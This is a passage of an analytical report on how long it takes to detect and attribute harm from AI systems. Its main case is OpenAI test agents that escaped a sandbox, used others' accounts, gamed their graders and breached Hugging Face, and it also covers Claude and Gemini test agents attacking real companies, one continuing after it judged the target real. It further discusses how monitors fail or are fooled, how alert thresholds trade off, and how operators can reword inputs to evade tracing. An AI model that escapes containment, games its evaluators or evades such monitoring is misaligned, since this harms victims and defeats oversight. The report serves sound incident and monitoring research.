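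So on 27 June OpenAI's staff knew what was happening and which test was responsible, but the order to stop came 22 days later, on 19 July. On this reading, OpenAI's monitoring worked and the people who received its output made the wrong decision.

There are reasons to judge the call less harshly. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so someone on call may well have expected its agents to scan a network. Nobody had yet attacked Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, but it writes that even on 5 and 6 July, after the store had failed, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. The decision time could therefore fairly start later than 27 June.

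On 5 July, eight days after the June alert, the staff also took the store offline. Over the next day they rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used, but did not change the agents. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet from the rebuilt store less than 47 hours after it came online.

The sighting in late May moves detection even earlier. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not record what the team did next, or whether it recognised the behaviour as a problem. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), in The Next Web, treats this sighting as the moment when OpenAI saw its models escaping and let the evaluation run. The technical report dates the decision to let the evaluation run a month later, on 27 June, so relying on the press account alone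 would add a month to the decision time.

### What each choice does to the result

The onset is just as open to argument. The table below combines some defensible choices.

| The harm begins with | Detection on | Detection takes | From detection to the first stopped runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access, 26 May | 26 May, internal team | Under a day | 54 days |
| Internet access, 26 May | 27 June | 32 days | 22 days |
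| Control of the package store, 26 June | 27 June | At most 28 hours | 22 days |
| First message, 12 May | 19 July | 67 days 19 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Internet access after the rebuild, 8 July | 19 July | 11 days 12 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First data from Hugging Face, 11 July | 19 July | 8 days 7 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Every row uses the same log, but detection takes from less than a day to more than two months, and stopping the runs takes from hours to almost eight weeks. A company that wanted to show it decides quickly would choose one of the last three rows, while a critic would choose the first.

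OpenAI has in effect chosen the fifth. Its report begins the incident on 8 July, when agents found a new way out, and describes the events of May, June and early July as activity "prior to" the incident. The rule adopted earlier allows a new onset only after a confirmed fix, so it gives a different answer. The rebuilt store held for less than two days, although it resisted three early attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, which may have looked like confirmation. The repair also addressed flaws in the store but not the agents' habit of looking for a way out.

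OpenAI's findings support treating the events of May to July as one story. The internal research model went through part of its training while the improvised message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found that the model had received rewards for exploiting its surroundings, and that this behaviour had increased as training went on. The July agents had therefore practised it in May and June. OpenAI could reply that different workloads produced some of the May events, and it says it has no evidence linking the internet activity of 26 May to the break-in. That is a fair reason to leave those events out of an account of how the agents entered Hugging Face, but a weaker reason to leave them out of an account of how long OpenAI took to respond to escaped agents.

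The first stray file, on 20 April, is a poor choice of onset because a misplaced file harms nobody, although choosing it would give the longest detection time, 90 days. The first message, on 12 May, is a poor choice for the same reason. Internet access on 26 May is easier to defend, because OpenAI had forbidden it and the agents immediately used other people's accounts. If that is the onset and the June alert counts as detection, it took 32 days to detect the problem, less than a day to trace it, and 22 days to reach an order that stopped it.

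The end of the incident could also be dated to several points. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using models from the same family as the one at fault. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model at fault, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more copy from the same family. Remediation took about a day if it ended on the earliest of these dates and ten days if it ended on the last. Ten days is longer than the eight between the first stolen data and the alert, so even if detection is dated to 19 July, it isn't certain which stage was slowest. The harm had stopped growing by about 20 July, so the later dates measure how long OpenAI took to make sure it had stopped.

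### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's own response took a different course. It contained the intruder without waiting to find out whose it was, as on the parallel path described earlier. By the time it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It still did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether the attacker had tampered with a commercial model or used one whose weights anyone can download.

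Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but did not give the hour. If its week begins on a Monday, it detected the intrusion between 43 hours and about five days after the agents obtained the first data. Attribution then took between four and seven days, until the two companies matched their evidence on 20 July.

An automated system that used a language model to sort security signals raised the alarm, and Hugging Face credits the correlation of those signals with revealing the compromise. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* (in Finnish) reports that co-founder Thomas Wolf later described the first signs to an audience in Helsinki. The security team saw many attempts at once, some of them clumsy, and the parallel activity suggested that the attacker was not an ordinary human.

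Hugging Face then used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. It first tried leading commercial models, several of them according to Wolf, through their providers' services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, compared with the days it says such work would usually take. It does not say how much the refusals added to its response time.

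It is also unclear how much of the drop in activity was due to Hugging Face's response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, for reasons they could not establish. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, though some agents carried on into the 13th. The drop probably came before Hugging Face noticed anything, so attributing all of it to the company's containment would make containment look faster than it was.

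Hugging Face's first post described movement through its systems "over a weekend". Its technical timeline of 27 July covered about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian firm noze. That period includes the agents' preparations on outside machines. The activity inside Hugging Face's own systems lasted roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which draws on the same timeline.

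The companies' timelines do not match exactly either. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face dates the agents' first command with full control of an outside machine to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first confirmed full control of a customer's workload on Modal, a cloud service, at 11:34 that day. If both mean the same machine, the accounts differ by seven and a half hours. The companies may have recovered different logs or applied different standards of proof. The gap is negligible compared with an interval of eight days, but it is longer than the time between OpenAI's alert and its order to stop.

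### Who noticed what, and when

Accounts of OpenAI's discovery differ, which affects the shortest intervals most. Reuters reported in July (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, The Straits Times) that OpenAI did not realise its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. Two sources said staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

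OpenAI's later report agrees with much of this. According to the report, the alert at 12:03 on 19 July started the investigation, a detail Reuters had been unable to establish. But if anyone saw clues on the 18th, detection came as much as 36 hours earlier, and the time from detection to stopping the runs could grow from five and a half hours to more than 41. The eight-day figure would shrink by less than a fifth. Anyone who cites the five-and-a-half-hour figure as evidence of a fast response is relying on OpenAI's account alone.

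The companies' first contact is also in dispute. Reuters' sources, including Wolf, put it on or around 20 July, while OpenAI says that it approached Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer. Both accounts can be true if the sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's own involvement. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison, lists the sequence that OpenAI gave. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that the incidents were the same.

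The two companies had been in touch for three days, but each held only part of the evidence. OpenAI had an internal record of agents misbehaving in a hacking test. Hugging Face's evidence was a set of stolen credentials and a description of an attack by a swarm of agents. A match between specific credentials, along with an OpenAI server name that Hugging Face had found in its own investigation, finally connected the two.

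The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. That would mean Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack first. OpenAI's report instead describes its own alert on 19 July, followed by its own message to Hugging Face. The complaint's allegations are unproven, but the difference matters for judging whether OpenAI's monitoring contributed anything.

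### What the independent investigation covered

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their account is the best evidence on the agents. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part, which left responders little time.

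Wijk and colleagues also disagree with Hugging Face about the purpose of the attack. Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes an attempt to cheat the evaluation, based on the inference that Hugging Face might host its reference solutions. They concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The purpose matters somewhat for the timeline, because an agent looking for an answer might stop once it found one. These agents found little that helped them fool the scorer, and the researchers give this as one reason the attack lost momentum.

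But the researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not cover earlier incidents from training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own network or OpenAI's investigation process. They therefore did not check the measured response times, which depend on the internal sighting in May, the reasoning of the on-call staff in June and the hours after the alert on 19 July. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but that is not an outside account.

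The three spent six days at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they value at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI commented on their draft, and its report drew in part on their investigation. Where the two reports agree about 8 to 13 July, neither is a fully independent check on the other, and both rely on records that OpenAI held.

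### Corrections since August

In September, new evidence moved the possible start of the incident back again. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Reuters reported his findings in *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, published in The Straits Times. He and others who reviewed the evidence said the behaviour looked like an attempt to map parts of Hugging Face's network, but they found no sign that it led to a breach.

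OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its August report mentions an agent using an exposed credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go further. OpenAI said it had privately notified Hugging Face about the flagged activity.

If unauthorised use of Hugging Face accounts counts as the harm, it began on 13 May, 67 days before the alert of 19 July. Detecting the probing may have taken four months, if no one at either company recognised it before an outsider did. The least damaging part of the case would then have been the slowest to detect.

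Reuters also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. In one, involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' role from the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, according to two people familiar with the matter. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the California complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The figure of 80 counts losses of control, not successful attacks. California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A spokesman for OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified,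 and pointed to the reports it had published (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

The dates of onset and first detection could change again if some of the undisclosed incidents involved the same model or package store. A timeline of this case should therefore show when it was compiled and list the onset and detection dates chosen for each interval, so that a later reader can replace one date without redoing the rest.

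## Measuring how long detection takes

Measuring detection time requires knowing when the harm began. Investigators can work this out from logs after the incident. Engineers can replay an old incident through today's monitors and see when an alert would have come. A company can also plant a test incident, whose start it knows to the second, and measure how long the alert takes.

### What each method can show

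Dating events from logs measures a real response to a real harm, and the July timeline uses this method. It needs logs that someone has kept and is allowed to read, and it covers only harms that somebody eventually found. A company that detected every known incident within a week may have good monitors, or it may have ongoing incidents that it hasn't detected yet. Detection times tend to look shortest for recent months, because a harm that began last month and will take a year to find isn't in the figures yet.

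Replaying an old record through the current monitor shows only whether the monitor would have raised an alert, and at what point. Engineers can easily repeat the test each time they change the monitor. But nobody has to read the alert during a replay, so the result leaves out the human part of the detection time.

A planted test includes those people. It can also show how many harms go unnoticed, because staff know how many they planted. However, staff can plant only harms they have thought of, and a team that expects a drill will probably react faster than one that doesn't.

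AI companies have published little about planted tests. After the July break-in, OpenAI announced tripwires and automated probes. The tripwires are traps that raise an alert when something touches them, and the probes regularly check whether OpenAI's controls work. OpenAI could measure detection times by recording the delay between each probe and the resulting alert.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) comes closest to a result. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, and with modest effort disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. METR says the software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models reason in writing when a task is hard, so METR concludes that it would be very hard for them to do the same. The summary gives no times, and "almost immediately"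 refers to a hypothetical monitor that reads the notes.

### OpenAI's replay of the July break-in

OpenAI has made the best-known replay claim. It now runs a monitor that reads its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI writes that if this monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

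OpenAI does not say which activity would have triggered the page. The agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and took the first data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. A page at 04:38 on 10 July would just about satisfy the claim, but would have come 52 hours after the agents reached the internet. The claim is therefore consistent with a detection time of anywhere from minutes to about two days.

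It is also weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident. OpenAI expanded the monitor in response to the break-in, when its staff already knew what the agents had done. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour in its reviews of past training and test runs. It does not say whether it tuned the live monitor in the same way, but a monitor adjusted to one incident will nearly always catch that incident.

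OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitor would have paged staff on an ordinary day. A monitor that paged them for every run would pass the replay. The replay also doesn't cover what staff would do after being paged, which matters because an alert on 27 June had already reached people who let the test continue.

The claim is still believable, because OpenAI found that the agents were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the test's graders. Such a monitor reads that kind of text. A fairer replay would freeze the monitor, then run it on incidents that its developers had never seen, chosen by someone outside the company. It would also report how many false pages the monitor sent in a normal week at the same setting. Incidents from other companies would work well, if those companies shared the transcripts.

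### Misuse: the GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against roughly 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the detection to mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked out how far the operation reached.

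Anthropic gives no start date for the attack, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. It writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, and that the group had stayed unnoticed long enough to launch its campaign. Some of the work continued across sessions over several days, but part of that may have happened after mid-September, while Anthropic was still finding accounts.

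The account does show how quickly a monitor would have had to work. In one example the AI took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and in another it took two to six hours to extract a database. Human operators spent two to 20 minutes on each. Together, these come to roughly three to ten and a half hours per target, not counting the work in between. A monitor that reacts only after a day of sustained activity would be too late to protect the first organisation but might still protect later ones.

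Anthropic, the provider, seems to have noticed first. It does not say whether any of the targets had already seen an intruder.

### Malfunction: three bugs in Claude

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error began on 5 August 2025 to send about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Software changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. One put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the model drop the most likely next word. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the routing error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

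Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Detection took days at most if measured to the first complaints, and about three weeks if measured to the investigation. The longer figure is safer because so few requests were affected that some of the early complaints may have had nothing to do with the bug.

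An example with invented rates shows how hard the fault was to notice. Suppose users complain about 2% of normal answers and 20% of faulty ones. When 0.8% of answers are faulty, the overall complaint rate rises from 2% to 2.14%, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation. When 16% are faulty, it rises to 4.9%, more than double the usual rate.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem too. The company checks its models with benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and it admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the finished task may not show a drop in performance. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which things had gone wrong, unless users had submitted them as feedback.

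The complaints were also contradictory. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, and a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay on it, so some people had problems while others saw nothing unusual. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine.

One fault can have several detection times, as the word-dropping bug did. Anthropic first saw it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It later recognised the same fault in Claude Opus 3 from user reports. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), at 18:30 UTC on 12 September, 17 or 18 days after the faulty software went out. This is an upper limit on the detection time for Opus 3, since staff must have noticed the fault somewhat before they posted.

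### Agentic harm: the test intrusions at Anthropic and Google

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), posted on 30 July, reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations while working on exercises about fictional companies. The exercises came from Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several AI developers. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

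| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the intrusions |
| 21 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| 23 July | Anthropic began its review, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its hacking tests |
| 24 July | It had identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | It told Irregular and contacted the three organisations |

Anthropic says the earliest intrusion happened in April but does not give the day, so detecting it took between 84 and 113 days. Almost all of that time passed before the review began. Staff then found suspicious transcripts within hours and all three incidents by the next day, although only six of the 141,006 test runs they reviewed were involved.

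The evidence was in the transcripts from the start. Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7, and in each the model eventually and correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real, but continued the attack. In another run, an internal research model reached the same conclusion and stopped. A monitor reading that reasoning could have raised an alert during the test, and Anthropic accepts that real-time log monitoring would have helped find the problem sooner.

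The remaining run has two detection times. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems and the model had obtained a security company's credentials. The intrusion that followed remained unknown until the July review.

The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. All these dates come from Anthropic, which was discussing an outside review with METR at the time. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident. The July search either missed it or did not cover the place where it happened, so the count of three was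 too low.

Google's case became public later still. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that in May 2026, agents running on Gemini, Google's model family, got into the systems of three real companies during tests by Irregular. Irregular says it informed the AI laboratories concerned in late July. If Google first heard then, detection took roughly two to three months and depended on a search that one rival began because of another's disclosure.

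Google did not think it needed to announce the incident, on the grounds that Gemini had stopped each time once it recognised that the company was real. It confirmed the case only in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed security lapse. An outsider counting public incidents in August would have found none for Google.

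### Who noticed first

| Class | Case | Who noticed first | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | GTG-1002 | Anthropic, the provider | Unknown, because there is no start date |
| Malfunction | Claude bugs | Users | Days to the first complaints, about three weeks to the investigation |
| Agentic | Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 84 to 113 days for the earliest intrusion |
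| Agentic | Google's tests | Apparently Irregular or another laboratory | Roughly two to three months |

The Hugging Face break-in could be added with a detection time anywhere from under a day to 67 days. None of these figures is typical of its class, because companies choose what to publish and when.

People outside the companies might notice some harms earlier. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists, rate collecting conversations that users post publicly among the most promising ways to spot AI systems acting outside human control. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents this way. But Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources alone are not enough to detect such behaviour in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most useful records are private. The intrusions in Anthropic's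 tests are consistent with this, since the decisive evidence was in transcripts that only Anthropic and its partner could search.

### How soon a laboratory would notice a rogue deployment

Agents could also keep running inside a laboratory without anyone's knowledge or permission, which METR calls a rogue deployment. METR studied this possibility for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

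This means that the company would find a large rogue deployment once it was looking for one. It does not give a detection time in days, because the time before anyone looks has no stated limit. In Anthropic's tests, nearly all of the delay came before anyone looked. Even an active investigation is not always enough, as OpenAI's response to the June alert showed.

The report's other findings are mixed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 documented incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to cover their tracks. METR found that working monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its conclusion about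 early 2026 may not hold for later models.

### The false-alarm problem

Because harmful sessions are rare, it is hard to run a sensitive monitor on everything and have people read what it flags. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would have to read about 1,000 harmless sessions a day to find nine harmful ones.

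```
real alerts      10 × 0.9          =      9
false alarms     999,990 × 0.001   =  1,000
total alerts                          1,009
review time      1,009 × 10 min    =    168 hours a day
```

Only one alert in 112 is real, although the monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless sessions. Reading every alert, at ten minutes each, takes seven people on duty around the clock.

Detection time runs until someone reads the alert, because an unread alert does not mean that anyone has recognised a problem. Suppose the provider can pay for only 120 hours of review a day. Its staff clear 720 alerts daily, and the backlog grows by 289 a day. If they read alerts in order of arrival, a new one waits 2.8 days after the first week and 12 days after a month. During a 12-day wait, a harm that doubles every three days grows sixteenfold, even though the monitor has not changed.

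Tired reviewers may make detection slower. Sidhu and colleagues expect it to become harder to balance sensitivity against the burden of alerts as AI systems and their monitors grow. Bollinger and colleagues found that people review an agent's work less critically once it has proved useful. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next alert too.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting concerning activity and reserves round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts. In the illustration, an alert arrives every 86 seconds, which is too often for staff to treat each one as an emergency.

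False alarms are a smaller problem when there is less to monitor. At the same error rates, the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed would have produced about 141 false alarms and five real ones. Reading them would have taken roughly 24 hours, or a few days if each long transcript needed half an hour. False alarms are therefore a poor reason to leave high-risk tests unmonitored, even if they are a serious obstacle for a product with millions of users.

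### What a higher threshold costs

The provider could raise the threshold at which the monitor flags a session. Suppose this cuts false alarms to a tenth of their previous number but lowers the share of harmful sessions caught from 90% to 60%, and complaints or other routes reveal the missed ones after 30 days. These figures are also invented, and an alert that staff read the same day counts as a detection time of zero days.

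| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions caught each day | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Alerts each day | 1,009 | 106 |
| Review time each day | 168 hours | 18 hours |
| Average detection time, no backlog | 3 days | 12 days |
| Average detection time, 12-day backlog | 13.8 days | Does not arise with 120 hours of review |

With enough reviewers, the lower threshold gives a much shorter average detection time. With 120 hours of review a day, it keeps that advantage for just under a month, after which the higher threshold gives the shorter average. A company that averaged only the incidents its monitor caught would report same-day detection at the higher threshold, leaving out the four harmful sessions a day that took a month to surface.

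A higher threshold reduces detection less when the monitor has several chances to catch a harm. If a monitor caught 60% of harmful sessions and each session were an independent trial, a campaign of five sessions would go undetected only about once in a hundred times. In practice, a monitor that misses one session will often miss the next for the same reason, so the true rate is higher. A persistent group like GTG-1002 still gives a monitor with a high threshold several chances, whereas an agent that deletes a database in one session gives it only one.

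Providers can partly avoid this choice by adding a slower, more careful automated check between the monitor and the reviewers. If that check discarded 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, the 1,009 alerts would shrink to about 59, or ten hours of reading a day, and the provider would still catch 8.5 of the ten harmful sessions. This works only if the check makes different mistakes from the monitor. The check also delays every detection by its running time, which matters much more for an intrusion that finishes in three hours than for a harm that doubles in days.

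## Measuring how long it takes to trace a harm to a model

Once someone has read an alert and recognised a problem, investigators have to answer four questions about its source. They tend to answer these at different times, and each countermeasure depends on a different answer. The last column shows when investigators could answer each question about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

| Question | Countermeasures that need the answer | Answered in the July case |
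|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | Preparing for an intruder that works at machine speed | By 16 July |
| Which model? | Asking the right provider for help; withdrawing the model | 20 July |
| Whose account or deployment? | Banning the account; stopping the test run | 20 July |
| Which fault inside the system? | Retraining the model; repairing its software | By 26 August |

Blocking an intruder needs none of these answers, and Hugging Face did it while the attacking model was still unknown.

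Attribution time doesn't include the search for the fault, which can take much longer. In the July case, up to 37 days passed between the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible and OpenAI's published finding that training had rewarded them for exploiting their surroundings. A timeline should list that search separately, because only the permanent fix has to wait for it.

Investigators sometimes know which model was involved from the start. A provider that catches a customer misusing its service, for example, already knows both the model and the account. When bugs degraded Claude's answers in August 2025, the model was also known, and the work went into finding the fault. Knowing the model doesn't settle what happened, however. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that on 21 July, when the source was no longer in doubt, the two companies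 still described materially different routes into Hugging Face.

### Tracing an agent through a provider's logs

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to find the account behind an agent. The victim sees what the agent did, but not which model or account was behind it. The provider logs every request and the account that sent it, but can't see what the agent did in the outside world. Investigators can link the two through police requests, payment records and network data, but each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations.

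Matching evidence sometimes connects the two sides, as the stolen credentials did for OpenAI and Hugging Face. But credentials identify their owner, who may be another victim. Attackers can also reveal the model by mistake. *Say Shibboleth*, a study of attacking agents discussed below, cites a campaign in which investigators identified the model as DeepSeek from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had left exposed.

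Chocron and colleagues propose a more systematic method. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it and notes the time. It then asks the provider to search its logs for that content within a narrow period around that time. If the agent's operator isn't trying to hide, a unique reference code is enough. In their tests, a search found every code that reached the logs.

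An operator trying to hide can have another program reword everything before the model sees it. For such cases, the researchers planted combinations of properties that the agent needs for its task, such as a topic, a tone or a page layout. The table gives the results when they planted five properties and accepted a match on three or four of them.

| Type of agent | Marked sessions found | After general rewording | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
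|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversing with people | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The number of false matches matters as much as the hit rate. If 10,000 conversations (an invented figure) were active during the period searched, the method would return about 150 false matches along with the conversation investigators wanted. A stricter setting, with nine planted properties and a match on six, would cut the false matches to about 20 but find the right conversation only 79% of the time. Planting a second set of properties later would narrow the list but take more time.

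The method also works only while the agent is active, because the agent has to read the planted content. To trace a harm that has already stopped, investigators need whatever records the provider has kept. Chocron and colleagues assume that providers keep logs only for a limited time, so slow detection can make attribution impossible. If a provider deleted its logs after 30 days, to take another invented figure, a victim who noticed an intrusion on day 31 could never learn which account was behind it. The earliest intrusion by Anthropic's models in 2026 went unnoticed for at least 84 days, but Anthropic could still trace it because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests.

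A model that someone runs on their own machine leaves no provider log, and Chocron and colleagues exclude such models from their method. If a hosting company runs an open-weight model for its customers, that company holds the log and the model's developer has nothing to search. An attack may also involve several models. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against Mexican government bodies, so an investigator would have needed logs from two providers.

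### Identifying a model from what it writes

A text alone may be enough to identify who made the model that wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading models one text at a time and asked where it came from. The models were very good at telling whether AI was involved. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Texts in which AI had reworded or polished a person's ideas were harder to recognise, and the best model identified 81% of them.

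The researchers then used stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. The strongest detector, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but only 35% of those from the other eight companies. It named the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that the models' developers trained them on Claude's output. This misattribution might lead someone defrauded with the help of Kimi K3 to contact Anthropic and lose time waiting to learn that it has no record of the conversation.

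New models are a problem for purpose-built detectors too. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) introduces a method that picks the family of models most likely to have produced a text. When both the subject area and the model version were new to the method, it identified the correct family 74.27% of the time, nine percentage points better than the next best method. Investigators will often face those conditions, since people who misuse AI can switch to a new model on the day it comes out.

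An investigator who can question the system directly is more likely to identify the model. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked models to write 294 numbers between 1 and 355 on instinct. Models tend to produce different numbers and patterns, and a classifier trained on 51 models identified the right one 92.72% of the time from a single answer and 97.12% from four. This method could show which model runs a company's customer-service assistant, but not which one wrote a phishing email, because the recipient can't question that model.

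These results come from tests in which the right model was always on the list. Unless a method allows for "none of these", it will misidentify an unlisted model as one on the list. Methods can also do much worse on new data. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a fingerprint based on how a service counts the words and word fragments in a request. The fingerprint was perfect during development, but on data that the researchers had set aside, it could be applied to only half the cases, and among those it recognised only half the true matches.

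In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) studied how a victim like Hugging Face, which can see only what the attacking agent does to its systems, could identify the model behind it. They built decoy services that appeared to hold valuable credentials but required visitors to name their model and write a short justification first. They then compared the wording with samples from known models. The stated name and writing style together identified the right model among 15 candidates 90% of the time on average. A separate test identified the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, from four candidates in 92% of runs.

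The agents' own statements about their identity were less reliable. In 32% of runs the agent gave at least one false name, often that of an older model. When the researchers told agents to conceal their identity, the names became uninformative, but the agents' writing was still useful evidence. The method works only if the decoy is in place before the attack, the agent visits it, and the defender already has a few recorded attacks by each model it wants to recognise.

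All of these methods identify a model but not an account, so during a response they mainly help the victim work out which provider to contact. If the provider can't find the account, responders have to rely on measures at the victim's end.

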